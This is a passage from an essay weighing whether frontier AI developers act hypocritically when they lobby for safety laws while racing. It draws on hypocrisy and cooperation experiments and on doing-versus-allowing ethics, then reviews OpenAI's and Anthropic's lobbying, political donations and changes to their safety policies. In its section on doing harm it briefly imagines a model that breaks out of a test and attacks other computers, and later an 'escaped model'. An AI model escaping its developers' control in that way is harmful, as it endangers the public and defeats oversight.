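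In *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, Sparkman and Attari (2020) tested whether the advocate's identity matters. Their 2,204 participants read about a woman recommending a renewable electricity programme that cost about 10% more than the standard one. She was either a leading scientist or a neighbour, and her way of life was highly sustainable, somewhat sustainable or unsustainable. In the unsustainable version, she hadn't joined the programme herself.

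All three studies scored credibility from −1 to +1.

| Study and speaker | Credibility with greener habits | Credibility with wasteful habits | Effect on what the audience wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, researcher (home energy) | 0.55 | 0.00 | Less intention to save energy |
| 2019, researcher (home energy) | 0.51 | 0.07 | Support about 0.2 points lower on a 5-point scale, for five of six policies |
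| 2020, scientist | 0.56 | 0.18 | Interest in the programme fell from 3.08 to 2.57 out of 5 |
| 2020, neighbour | 0.59 | 0.31 | Interest fell from 3.05 to 2.87 out of 5 |

The table compares the somewhat sustainable speaker with the unsustainable one for the 2020 study. The highly sustainable speaker was no more credible than the somewhat sustainable one and drew slightly less interest in the programme, though that difference could easily be chance. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people may feel judged by someone who behaves so well and resent her for it.

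The falls in credibility are large, partly because of what participants were asked. They rated their agreement with six statements in the earlier studies and seven in the 2020 one, including that the speaker's behaviour matches her advice and that she has good reasons for it. Some of the fall therefore shows only that participants noticed the mismatch. The effect on policy support is a better test of whether hypocrisy damages a cause, and it is much smaller. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from no effect.

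Attari and colleagues also report that 69 of the 81 participants who found the researcher most credible supported his carbon tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who found him least credible. But people who already favour a tax may be readier to trust a man who recommends one, so this doesn't show that his credibility won them over. The 0.2-point difference is firmer evidence, because participants were randomly assigned which house they read about.

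A second experiment in the 2019 paper, with 1,772 participants, tested whether advocates can regain credibility. Some participants read that a researcher who used to fly all over the world now flew to only two talks a year, or had stopped flying. Others read about similar improvements to his home. Even partial reform raised his credibility to about the level of a researcher who had always had a small footprint. If the same is true of AI companies, modest and visible restraint, such as Anthropic's delayed training run, might win back a good deal of trust. But participants could take the reform in the story as fact, whereas the public can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up.

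The main result has held up in repeated surveys, but most of these were run by Attari and her colleagues, with American volunteers and invented speakers. There is also some evidence from real campaigns. In a 2018 study that Attari and colleagues cite, Kraft-Todd and others found that people promoting solar panels persuaded more residents to install them if they had panels of their own.

A newer preprint by an independent group is less worrying for advocates. Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate Hypocrisy Attacks Are Bipartisan, but Their Impact Is Unequal*, asked Americans to rate environmentally harmful acts from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). In their first study, 256 participants gave the acts an average of 4.44 when the person committing them had said nothing about the environment, and 2.53 when she had preached against them. In the second, 706 participants read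 about politicians, and the corresponding averages were 3.49 and 2.83.

The penalty for hypocrisy was smaller among people who strongly supported climate policy. Niella and colleagues think these people care more about what somebody does than about what she says. Or they may already have considered the acts wrong, which left less room for their ratings to fall. Reading about hypocrisy made participants angrier and more frustrated, but had no detectable effect on how they divided $100 between an environmental charity, a group that denies climate change and a neutral charity. None of the charities was connected to the politicians, so the result doesn't show that a hypocrite's own campaign would keep its donors.

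These experiments are an imperfect guide to how people see AI leaders. In the studies by Attari and her colleagues, the speaker always gives personal advice that she may then fail to follow. She never asks only for a law and promises to obey it once it passes. A speaker who did might lose less credibility, or listeners might ignore the distinction and expect her to change her behaviour before the law requires it. The studies also measure public opinion, while AI companies mainly need to persuade legislators, who, as Attari and her colleagues note, respond more to organised activists than to public opinion.

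### When the conduct serves the cause

A climate scientist can defend a flight by saying it helps her cause, for instance because she can persuade a minister more easily in person. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier in much the same way, since he thinks it lets the company influence its rivals. Either defence could be true, and if so, the advocate isn't making an unjustified exception of herself, because she would accept the same reason from anyone else whose work required it.

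But the defence depends on what the conduct achieves, and that needs evidence. On flying, Sparkman and Attari cite work suggesting that experts can fly substantially less without harming their academic success. A scientist who says that her career requires a dozen conferences a year therefore needs to explain why. That work doesn't show whether she should fly to testify before a parliament, which might do far more good than a conference.

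For a developer, good evidence would concern particular safety practices. If rivals adopted one soon after Anthropic did, and their staff said they had been losing recruits for lack of it, that would support Amodei's idea of a race to the top. This evidence would be much weaker if the rivals had already planned the change or a regulator was about to require it. Anthropic would also have to show that rivals followed because it was at the front of the race.

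The benefit also has to be weighed against the harm. One scientist's flight adds very little to global warming and hardly makes anyone else fly. A frontier developer is responsible for a much larger share of the danger, and Amodei admits that Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole field. Evidence that Anthropic had improved its rivals' safety practices wouldn't be enough if it had also left them less time to apply those practices.

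The distinction between necessary and frivolous flights is helpful here too. Safety researchers may need a frontier model to study its dangers, but that doesn't mean the company needs to release the model widely or use it to develop its successor straight away. Anthropic could say that it needs the revenue from releases to pay for the research, or that it would lose its influence if it waited. Evidence that safety researchers need the model doesn't establish either claim.

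## Whether building a dangerous technology differs from failing to help

A rich woman who campaigns for a wealth tax but sends the Treasury nothing extra is failing to help people. A developer that campaigns for a law while training dangerous models is putting people at risk. Someone could accept the tax campaigner's whole defence and still think it a poor excuse for an AI company. The objection has four steps:

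1. A person who withholds a voluntary payment leaves others without a benefit.
2. A developer that builds a dangerous model exposes others to a danger that comes from its own work.
3. It takes a stronger justification to endanger people than to leave them without help.
4. So "I will stop if you stop" may excuse withholding a contribution without excusing the imposition of a risk.

The third step is the controversial one.

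### Doing harm and allowing it

Suppose a woman is driving five people to hospital for an anti-venom they will die without. She passes a stranger who will die unless she stops to help. She may drive on, because the five would die if she stopped. Now suppose the stranger is healthy but blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by driving over him. Most people think she must not do it. In both cases one man dies and five people live if she keeps driving, but she would be letting him die in the first and killing him in the second. The second case comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys her work and the rest of this debate.

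Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. Someone who removes a barrier to it, or just fails to stop it, allows harm. Foot thought the right not to suffer interference is generally stronger than the right to receive help, so interfering with someone generally needs more justification than failing to help them.

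Warren Quinn tried to show why harming someone is worse than failing to help. He argued that if others were allowed to kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this argument doesn't pick out anything special about rights against interference. Fiona Woollard answers that a person's body and belongings are really hers only if other people may neither damage them for their own purposes nor demand their use whenever that would do more good. The tax campaigner relies on the second protection when she keeps her money, whereas a developer whose model might injure strangers threatens the first.

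James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith seems no worse than Jones, even though Smith killed his cousin and Jones only let his die.

Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction, although he thinks Rachels' argument is bad, because a factor can matter in some cases and not in others. He objects that no definition both sorts the cases correctly and explains why the difference should matter. We might say, for example, that people merely allow a harm if it would have happened had they never existed. This gives the wrong answer when a king refuses to feed his spendthrift younger brother, who then starves. If the king had never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and eaten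 well, so the definition implies that the king killed him rather than let him die.

Quinn answered the bathtub case by arguing that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad, even though killing is harder to justify. The police need less justification than other citizens to enter a home uninvited, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as anyone else's. Quinn's answer fits the dispute about AI well because that dispute is about which justifications are good enough.

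If Rachels and Kagan are right, the third step of the objection fails, but that doesn't obviously help the developers. It could equally mean that the tax campaigner needs a better excuse, as Cohen suspected.

The kind of harm a developer does is also hard to classify. A developer whose model breaks out of a test and attacks other computers has started the sequence that leads to the harm. If a terrorist uses a model to design a weapon, the terrorist does the harm and the developer has made it easier. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat removing a barrier to harm as a separate category. They think people must sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. A developer's part in the misuse of its model may belong near that category. Woollard argues that how to classify the role of people who design machines depends partly on conventions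 that society has yet to establish. Still, the developer in either case is unlike someone who fails to help by keeping her money.

Someone who slips poison into another person's meals has killed him if he dies, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving, so it may not be enough for developers to reply that they impose only a risk. But almost anything we do could have terrible effects in the distant future, and Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that a strict rule against doing harm would therefore paralyse us. Charlotte Unruh responds that what matters is whether the conduct raises anybody's risk, judged beforehand. A trip to the shops hardly does, but AI leaders can't easily say the same about their models, since they have published lists of the dangers.

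### Conditional cooperators in experiments

People often make their own good behaviour depend on other people's, and economists have measured how often. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens worth real money. The students could keep their tokens or put them into a shared project, which paid every member of the group 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Each token given therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens but earned the group 1.6. Each student would end up with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, but only 20 if they all kept everything. A student who gave everything while the others gave nothing would be left with 8, and the others would get 28 each.

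The students wrote down how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20. In every group, the experimenters picked one student at random and used her answers to set her contribution, so the answers had real consequences. The other three gave amounts they had fixed in advance. The students played only once, so nobody could profit from a reputation for generosity.

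Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Most of them gave somewhat less than the others' average, and only four students matched the others exactly. Thirteen gave nothing whatever the others did. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three followed other patterns.

These findings have held up fairly well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, combined 17 replications, which together had more than 7,000 observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free-riding was frequent, and people who gave generously regardless of what others gave were very rare. The proportions vary by country. Kocher and colleagues reported in 2008 that 80.6% of their American subjects were conditional cooperators, compared with 44.4% of the Austrians and 41.7% of the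 Japanese.

Some of these people may have misunderstood the game. Ferraro and Vossler, and later Burton-Chellew and colleagues, had people play against computers, so nobody else gained from their contributions, and about half still looked like conditional cooperators. But Luccasen and Turocy (2020) studied the quarter or so of people who roughly match what others give, and found that most of them do so only when it makes the group better off overall. These people seem to understand the game and follow a social norm.

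An executive who says he would slow down if his rivals did is therefore describing a common attitude, although students playing for about $21 are weak evidence of how companies with investors behave. The experiments also give the leaders a reason to prefer a law to mutual promises. Fischbacher and colleagues expect cooperation to decline when people play repeatedly, because some give nothing and most of the rest give a little less than they see others give. If everybody gave 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 10 tokens would shrink to about 1 after ten rounds.

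### Who is in the game

Conditional cooperation seems fair in these experiments because the people who lose from it are the other players. They had tokens too, and if they gave nothing, they can't complain when someone else also gives nothing.

Suppose a fifth person, who has no tokens and never agreed to play, loses a quarter of a token for every token the players keep. If all four keep everything, he loses 20. When he asks one of them to stop, she can't justify refusing by saying that the other three are doing it too. Their selfishness may release her from an obligation to them, but she still has an obligation to him because he has done nothing to release her from it. The public is in his position in the AI race, since it bears the harm left out of the companies' payoffs in the earlier two-company example.

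The tax campaigner faces a similar difficulty with the hospital patients whom the tax would have helped. They aren't rich people who refused to pay, so she can't answer them by pointing to other millionaires either. She has to say that she doesn't owe them that much help. This may well be true, but a developer can't give that answer to the people it endangers, because they are asking it not to put them in danger rather than to help them.

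A developer can still reasonably complain that it would lose business if it held back while its rivals carried on. That is a complaint against the rivals and against a government that lets them continue. To justify itself to the public, the developer needs to explain how its stopping would affect the public.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Replaceability is the claim that if one developer stopped, another would do the same work, so little would change. The standard example comes from Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which puts a strain on the family that is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist points out that the laboratory will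 carry on without him, and that the next candidate would probably pursue the research more zealously.

Utilitarians judge acts by their total effect on welfare, so they would tell George to take the job. Williams objects that this ignores the special responsibility people have for their own actions, which they don't have for anyone else's.

Jonathan Glover is much closer to the utilitarians, but he also distrusts the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. In his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later published in Polish (Glover, 2003), he points out that a contract killer could use the same excuse. Glover thinks we should ask whether the excuse is true once we count all the consequences. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can do something more useful instead. His refusal may also make his colleagues think less of such research, whereas a rejected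 applicant would only grumble about the shortage of jobs. The scientist could take the job and campaign against weapons research, but Glover expects the campaign to fail because the scientist would look like a hypocrite to people who don't follow subtle arguments.

Glover admits that these effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might change nothing by refusing, while someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could change a great deal. Frontier developers are much more like Russell, since there are few of them and many people watch what they do.

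One person's choice can also influence other people's choices, which influence still more people, an effect Glover calls a spiral. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) gives the example of a political party whose losses discourage its remaining supporters from voting. Amodei's race to the top is an upward spiral, in which companies copy a safety practice after losing recruits to Anthropic. But if Anthropic's conduct has that much influence, he can't assume that a pause by Anthropic would have none. He could reply that a good safety practice attracts recruits while a pause may drive them away. That prediction may be right, but somebody would have to check it.

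Doing harm also doesn't become allowing harm just because someone else would have done it. Howard-Snyder imagines Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and Howard-Snyder thinks Hans's availability does nothing to lessen Franz's guilt. Training an AI model isn't like torture, since its developer doesn't intend the harm and may do a lot of good, but the example shows that being replaceable isn't enough to excuse someone.

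Glover separately considers the excuse that one's own share is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they have scruples, so each takes just one bean from every plate. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but all the plates are empty. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch, the same as before. This poses a problem for Sinnott-Armstrong's defence of the Sunday drive.

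### Choosing the lesser evil

George's colleague also said that the other candidate would be worse. If that is true, George would do some good by taking the job. A developer that considers its rivals reckless can make the same argument for staying in the race.

This argument is at its strongest in Williams's other example. Jim arrives in a small South American town where a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will let the rest go. If he refuses, a man called Pedro will kill them all. The villagers beg Jim to accept. Williams says only that it isn't obvious Jim should accept, not that he should refuse. Glover thinks that if Jim refused for the sake of his integrity, nineteen more people would die because of it, and he seems to be right about this case.

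The developers' case is weaker than Jim's. Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, while a developer has to guess what its rivals would do. The people at risk want Jim to act, but a developer doesn't have the public's agreement. Jim gains nothing from the killing and did nothing to bring about the threat, whereas a developer makes money from its choice, and its progress is one reason its rivals hurry.

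The developer would also have to be clearly safer than the company that would take its place. In another of Kamm's examples, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could divert it onto a track where it would kill five others. She must not divert it. A developer that is no safer than its replacement is much like a bystander who diverts the trolley. A developer that is only slightly safer, by its own estimate, is in a position that is not much better.

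A careful developer may worry that if it stopped and a careless rival then caused a disaster, it would be to blame. Williams rejects the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he writes that if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, like most people who use that phrase. Likewise, a rival that released an unsafe model would have chosen to do so, whatever the careful company had done. By the same reasoning, companies that say competition leaves them no choice but to race are choosing to race.

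### The benefits of AI

Amodei began his career as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for diseases that had affected his family. He went into AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up that work. He expects AI to bring large gains in medicine and science and to reduce poverty, and if he is right, people will also die because of delays in building it.

But the woman driving five people to hospital was also saving lives, and she still may not drive over the man in the road. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Mogensen and MacAskill's view that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. If so, a developer can't simply subtract the people its models might kill from the people they might cure. A cautious company fails to save the patients who die because a drug came two months late,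 but a reckless one helps to kill the people who die in an attack by its escaped model.

This comparison is unfair to developers in one respect. The man in the road gets nothing from the passengers' survival, whereas the people whom AI endangers may also benefit from it. Patients accept the risks of an operation for its benefits, but a surgeon asks them first, and no company can ask everybody in the world. A legislature can at least decide on behalf of its own citizens. That is a good argument for the law the companies want, but not for imposing the risk before that law exists.

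A developer also can't fully rely on both its replaceability and the benefits of its models to defend building them. If somebody else would build the same models at about the same time, benefits such as cures would arrive without this developer too. If it wants to be blamed only for the difference it makes, the same standard has to apply to the credit it takes.

### Whether a careful developer lowers the total risk

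Amodei argues that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. This would be the best answer to the objection, because a company that lowers everybody's risk isn't really imposing one. Besides the competition for recruits, he points to the safety methods Anthropic publishes, which other companies can adopt, and to detailed risk analyses, which help the public oversee the industry. Well-built AI may also be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. He denies that the plan is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

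Against this stands his own concession that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe would be *R* if Anthropic had never existed. Its good influence reduces that risk by a proportion *s*, the acceleration it causes increases it by a proportion *a*, and its own models add a risk of *r*. The total risk is then roughly:

*R* × (1 − *s*) × (1 + *a*) + *r*

If *R* is 10%, *s* is 20% and *r* is 1%, an acceleration that adds 5% to the others' risk brings the total to 9.4%, and Anthropic has made the world safer. If the acceleration adds 15%, the total is 10.2%, and Anthropic has made the world more dangerous with the same safety practices. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To estimate *a*, we would need to know how much sooner Anthropic's rivals reached each level of capability because of Anthropic.

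Amodei believes the company's record supports its strategy, and writes that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Giving up some of the lead should reduce the acceleration a little, but forgone revenue is better evidence of the company's motives than of its effect on the total risk.

The argument can't be true of every company, because the least careful developer can't lower the risk by replacing more careful rivals. Even for the most careful developer, the argument doesn't justify every training run. Anthropic could publish safety methods and risk analyses without being first, so Amodei needs to show that a leader's extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration.

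### The four cases side by side

A firm that pollutes a river while lobbying for a law against pollution is a useful fourth case to compare with the tax advocate, the climate advocate who flies and the AI developer that races.

| Agent | Act or omission | Share of the harm | Cost of acting alone | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax advocate who pays only what she owes | Omission | Adds none, but leaves some people without help | Part of her fortune | People whom the money would have helped |
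| Climate advocate who flies | Act | Tiny | Missed trips, and perhaps some influence | People all over the world, many of them not yet born |
| Developer that races | Act | Large, as one of about five | Modest for a short delay, ruinous for a complete stop | Everyone, including people who never use AI |
| Firm that pollutes while lobbying for a pollution law | Act | Large, if few firms use the river | Higher costs, and sales lost to dirtier rivals | People who live downstream |

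The developer is most like a firm that pollutes a river while lobbying for limits on pollution. Sincere lobbying may clear the firm of hypocrisy, but the people downstream would still want to know whether the river would be cleaner if the firm closed, and whether it had already installed every filter it could afford.

The developer's conduct is easier to defend than the factory's in two ways. The factory is certainly poisoning the river, while the worst harms from AI may never happen. A careful developer might also improve its rivals' practices, whereas a factory's dumping doesn't make its neighbours any cleaner. However, a river can often recover after a law passes, and some of the disasters that AI leaders warn about would be permanent. A developer that takes those warnings seriously has less reason than the factory to wait for the law before taking the precautions it can manage.

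## How companies' lobbying and commitments compare with their words

Public records partly show whether a developer pushes for the law it says it wants and takes the precautions it can in the meantime. Anyone can compare its leaders' speeches with its letters to legislators, its executives' campaign donations and the dated versions of its safety policy. But because a company is made up of many people, its record can contradict its leaders' speeches even if nobody in it has lied.

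### How an organisation contradicts itself without a liar

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them to, and because looking proper makes it easier to get money, staff and approval. These policies often fit the daily work badly, so managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, and everyone assumes in good faith that it follows the policy. Researchers call a lasting gap between stated policies and actual operations "decoupling".

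Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that organisations answer to several audiences who want incompatible things. They can satisfy one with talk, another with decisions and a third with actions. A city council might promise residents cleaner air, adopt the climate plan that the national government wants, and build a new road for drivers. In an AI company, the chief executive may warn the public while the lobbyists try to keep compliance cheap and the finance team promises investors growth, and all of them could be sincere.

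Brunsson meant "hypocrisy" more as a description than an insult, because he thought organisations under conflicting demands could hardly avoid it. Rossi's commitment account is stricter and doesn't require pretence, so a company full of honest people could still be a hypocrite if it professed a norm, failed to act on it and deflected the blame.

In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but doesn't carry it out, as would happen if a developer promised to test its models and then skipped the tests. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but this does little to achieve the policy's purpose. An example would be a developer that ran every test it had promised, when the tests couldn't show whether a model was dangerous. Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling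 was becoming more common as outsiders got better at checking whether organisations follow their own policies.

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen took a more hopeful view in 2013, arguing that companies' talk about social responsibility can go beyond their practice and help improve it. A company that announced only what it already did would never commit itself to anything better. Once it has announced an ideal, employees and critics can hold managers to it.

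Aspiration and decoupling look the same at first, since in both cases the company's words are better than its conduct. The difference shows when keeping the promise starts to require a sacrifice. If the talk was aspirational, practice should move towards it, people inside the company should be able to win arguments by quoting it, and managers should admit when they miss a target. If the company was decoupling, the gap will persist, or managers will soften the promise just before they have to act on it. Softening a promise can also be an honest response to new information, so it matters what reason the company gives and whether it accepts some other sacrifice instead.

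We can check what each developer did about particular bills, what it or its executives gave to political groups, and what happened to its safety promises.

### OpenAI

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023. Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's AI Act, though he soon said it had no plans to leave. In June, TIME published documents obtained from the European Commission showing that OpenAI had been lobbying on the Act since 2022. The company had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not "high risk" in itself, and that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put it to risky uses. Parliament's draft didn't treat such systems as inherently high risk.

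This lobbying doesn't directly contradict what Altman told the Senate. He proposed licences only above a certain level of capability, and GPT-3 was by then an old model. But he did not tell the senators that his company was trying to narrow the most advanced AI law then in preparation.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it targeted frontier models, covering those that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

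OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. In its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it suggested that companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI bills, which would have replaced binding rules with a voluntary arrangement. A few months later, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety standard to take their place. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had supported the moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

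OpenAI took a similar position on SB 53, the narrower transparency law that California passed in 2025. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreements were voluntary, so a company could have complied with the state law by signing an agreement it was free to end.

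Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's leaders spoke in favour of binding rules while the company opposed or tried to loosen the ones legislators proposed. Its preference for national rules explains why it opposed SB 1047, but not why the national arrangement it wanted in 2025 had no binding safety requirements. OpenAI has since asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements, including third-party audits, though Alex Bores accuses it of fighting mandatory audits in the states at the same time.

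The political donations of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fit the earlier pattern. He and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, according to federal filings cited in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, and it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

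Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, became the network's main target when he ran for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and he lost. Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. They put the network's total spending by mid-October at $28.4 million, so more than a quarter of it was spent against Bores.

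OpenAI says the money wasn't the company's. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, it acknowledged that AI companies have a responsibility to be clear about their positions and how they advocate for them. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," the company wrote. Employees who donate or advise campaigns "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", according to the statement as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

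That is a fair answer for a junior engineer but a weak one for the company's president, particularly when Lehane, who runs its lobbying, helped to found the group. In *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, Transformer criticizes the statement for omitting his role. Even if OpenAI never directed Leading the Future, readers needed to know about that role to judge how independent the group was.

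Many OpenAI staff objected too. Seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) follows the dispute through internal Slack messages. Brockman had been expected to give Leading the Future another $25 million this year. In May he said he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions, and in June he told staff that he had no plans to donate more. He said he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

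This episode gives some support to Christensen and his colleagues. After the June statement, one OpenAI researcher was glad that staff could now show it to people in Congress. But calling the donations a distraction is different from saying the group was wrong about regulation. Brockman signed OpenAI's appeal for limits on superintelligence five months later. If he had changed his mind about binding rules, he could have said when and why.

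OpenAI's safety promises have a mixed record. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both leaders left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote the level-playing-field defence into its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. The revised policy allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

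### Anthropic

Anthropic also tried to weaken SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked the legislature to remove the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred, and to drop a proposed new agency. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. Amodei then told Newsom, without endorsing the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The company was open about its lobbying, and its public position at the time was that disclosure mattered most. Still, it argued against giving a state some of the powers that Amodei now wants a federal agency to have.

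Anthropic's record since then matches its words better. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025, and the company endorsed SB 53 that September, before the legislature had voted on the final bill. SB 53 was fairly easy for Anthropic to support, because it mostly required developers to publish the kind of safety framework that the company already had. Supporting it was therefore weaker evidence of commitment than supporting a bill that would have forced Anthropic to change.

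Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and the same amount again in July. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports that the nonprofit opposes overriding state AI laws without a strong federal standard. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. It also said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

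This restriction means less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that can pay for its educational work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action is tied to two super PACs, one for each party, and the network spent about $15 million supporting Bores. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, reports that Public First Action received another $30 million from undisclosed sources. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that Amodei himself gave the network $1 million. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee in April, which its employees can fund. Federal law caps those gifts at $5,000 a person each year.

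But these donations support what Anthropic says publicly, whereas Brockman's went to a group that was trying to prevent much of what OpenAI says it wants. People who dislike corporate money in politics can object to both, but only Brockman's donations are evidence of a gap between words and conduct.

Anthropic's worst problem is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The original version, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0, which has no such promise.

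Williams and Freund compare the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It had also committed to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its future models, but now only recommends that level of security for the industry. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic rewrote several promises that resembled norm A as norm B.

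In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either. This comes close to means-ends decoupling, because Anthropic ran the tests as promised but they couldn't serve the purpose it had designed them for.

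The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. From the start in 2023, a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could relax them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. Anthropic therefore had a reputation for more than two years as a company that had bound itself, which is the strongest evidence in its record of what Rossi calls a specious appearance of conformity.

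thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were also dismayed at first but became more positive. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they think it is better for a company to admit what it won't do than to keep a promise it would break. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could have triggered a costly pause.

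Anthropic's decision in February to relax its own rule on automated research looks worse now that the company has asked the government for a stricter one. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By June Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and by November Amodei wanted a law to slow down the use of AI to build its successors.

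Norm B allows this if the company really presses for the law. Williams and Freund said in the spring that Anthropic's own reasoning implied it should campaign harder for regulation than it was doing. Since then, Anthropic has proposed a licensing power over releases, doubled its gift to Public First Action and asked for a legal speed limit. It also delayed a training run in November, though no written promise required it to. These steps don't restore the old commitment, but they are hard to explain if Anthropic was only looking for an excuse to do less.

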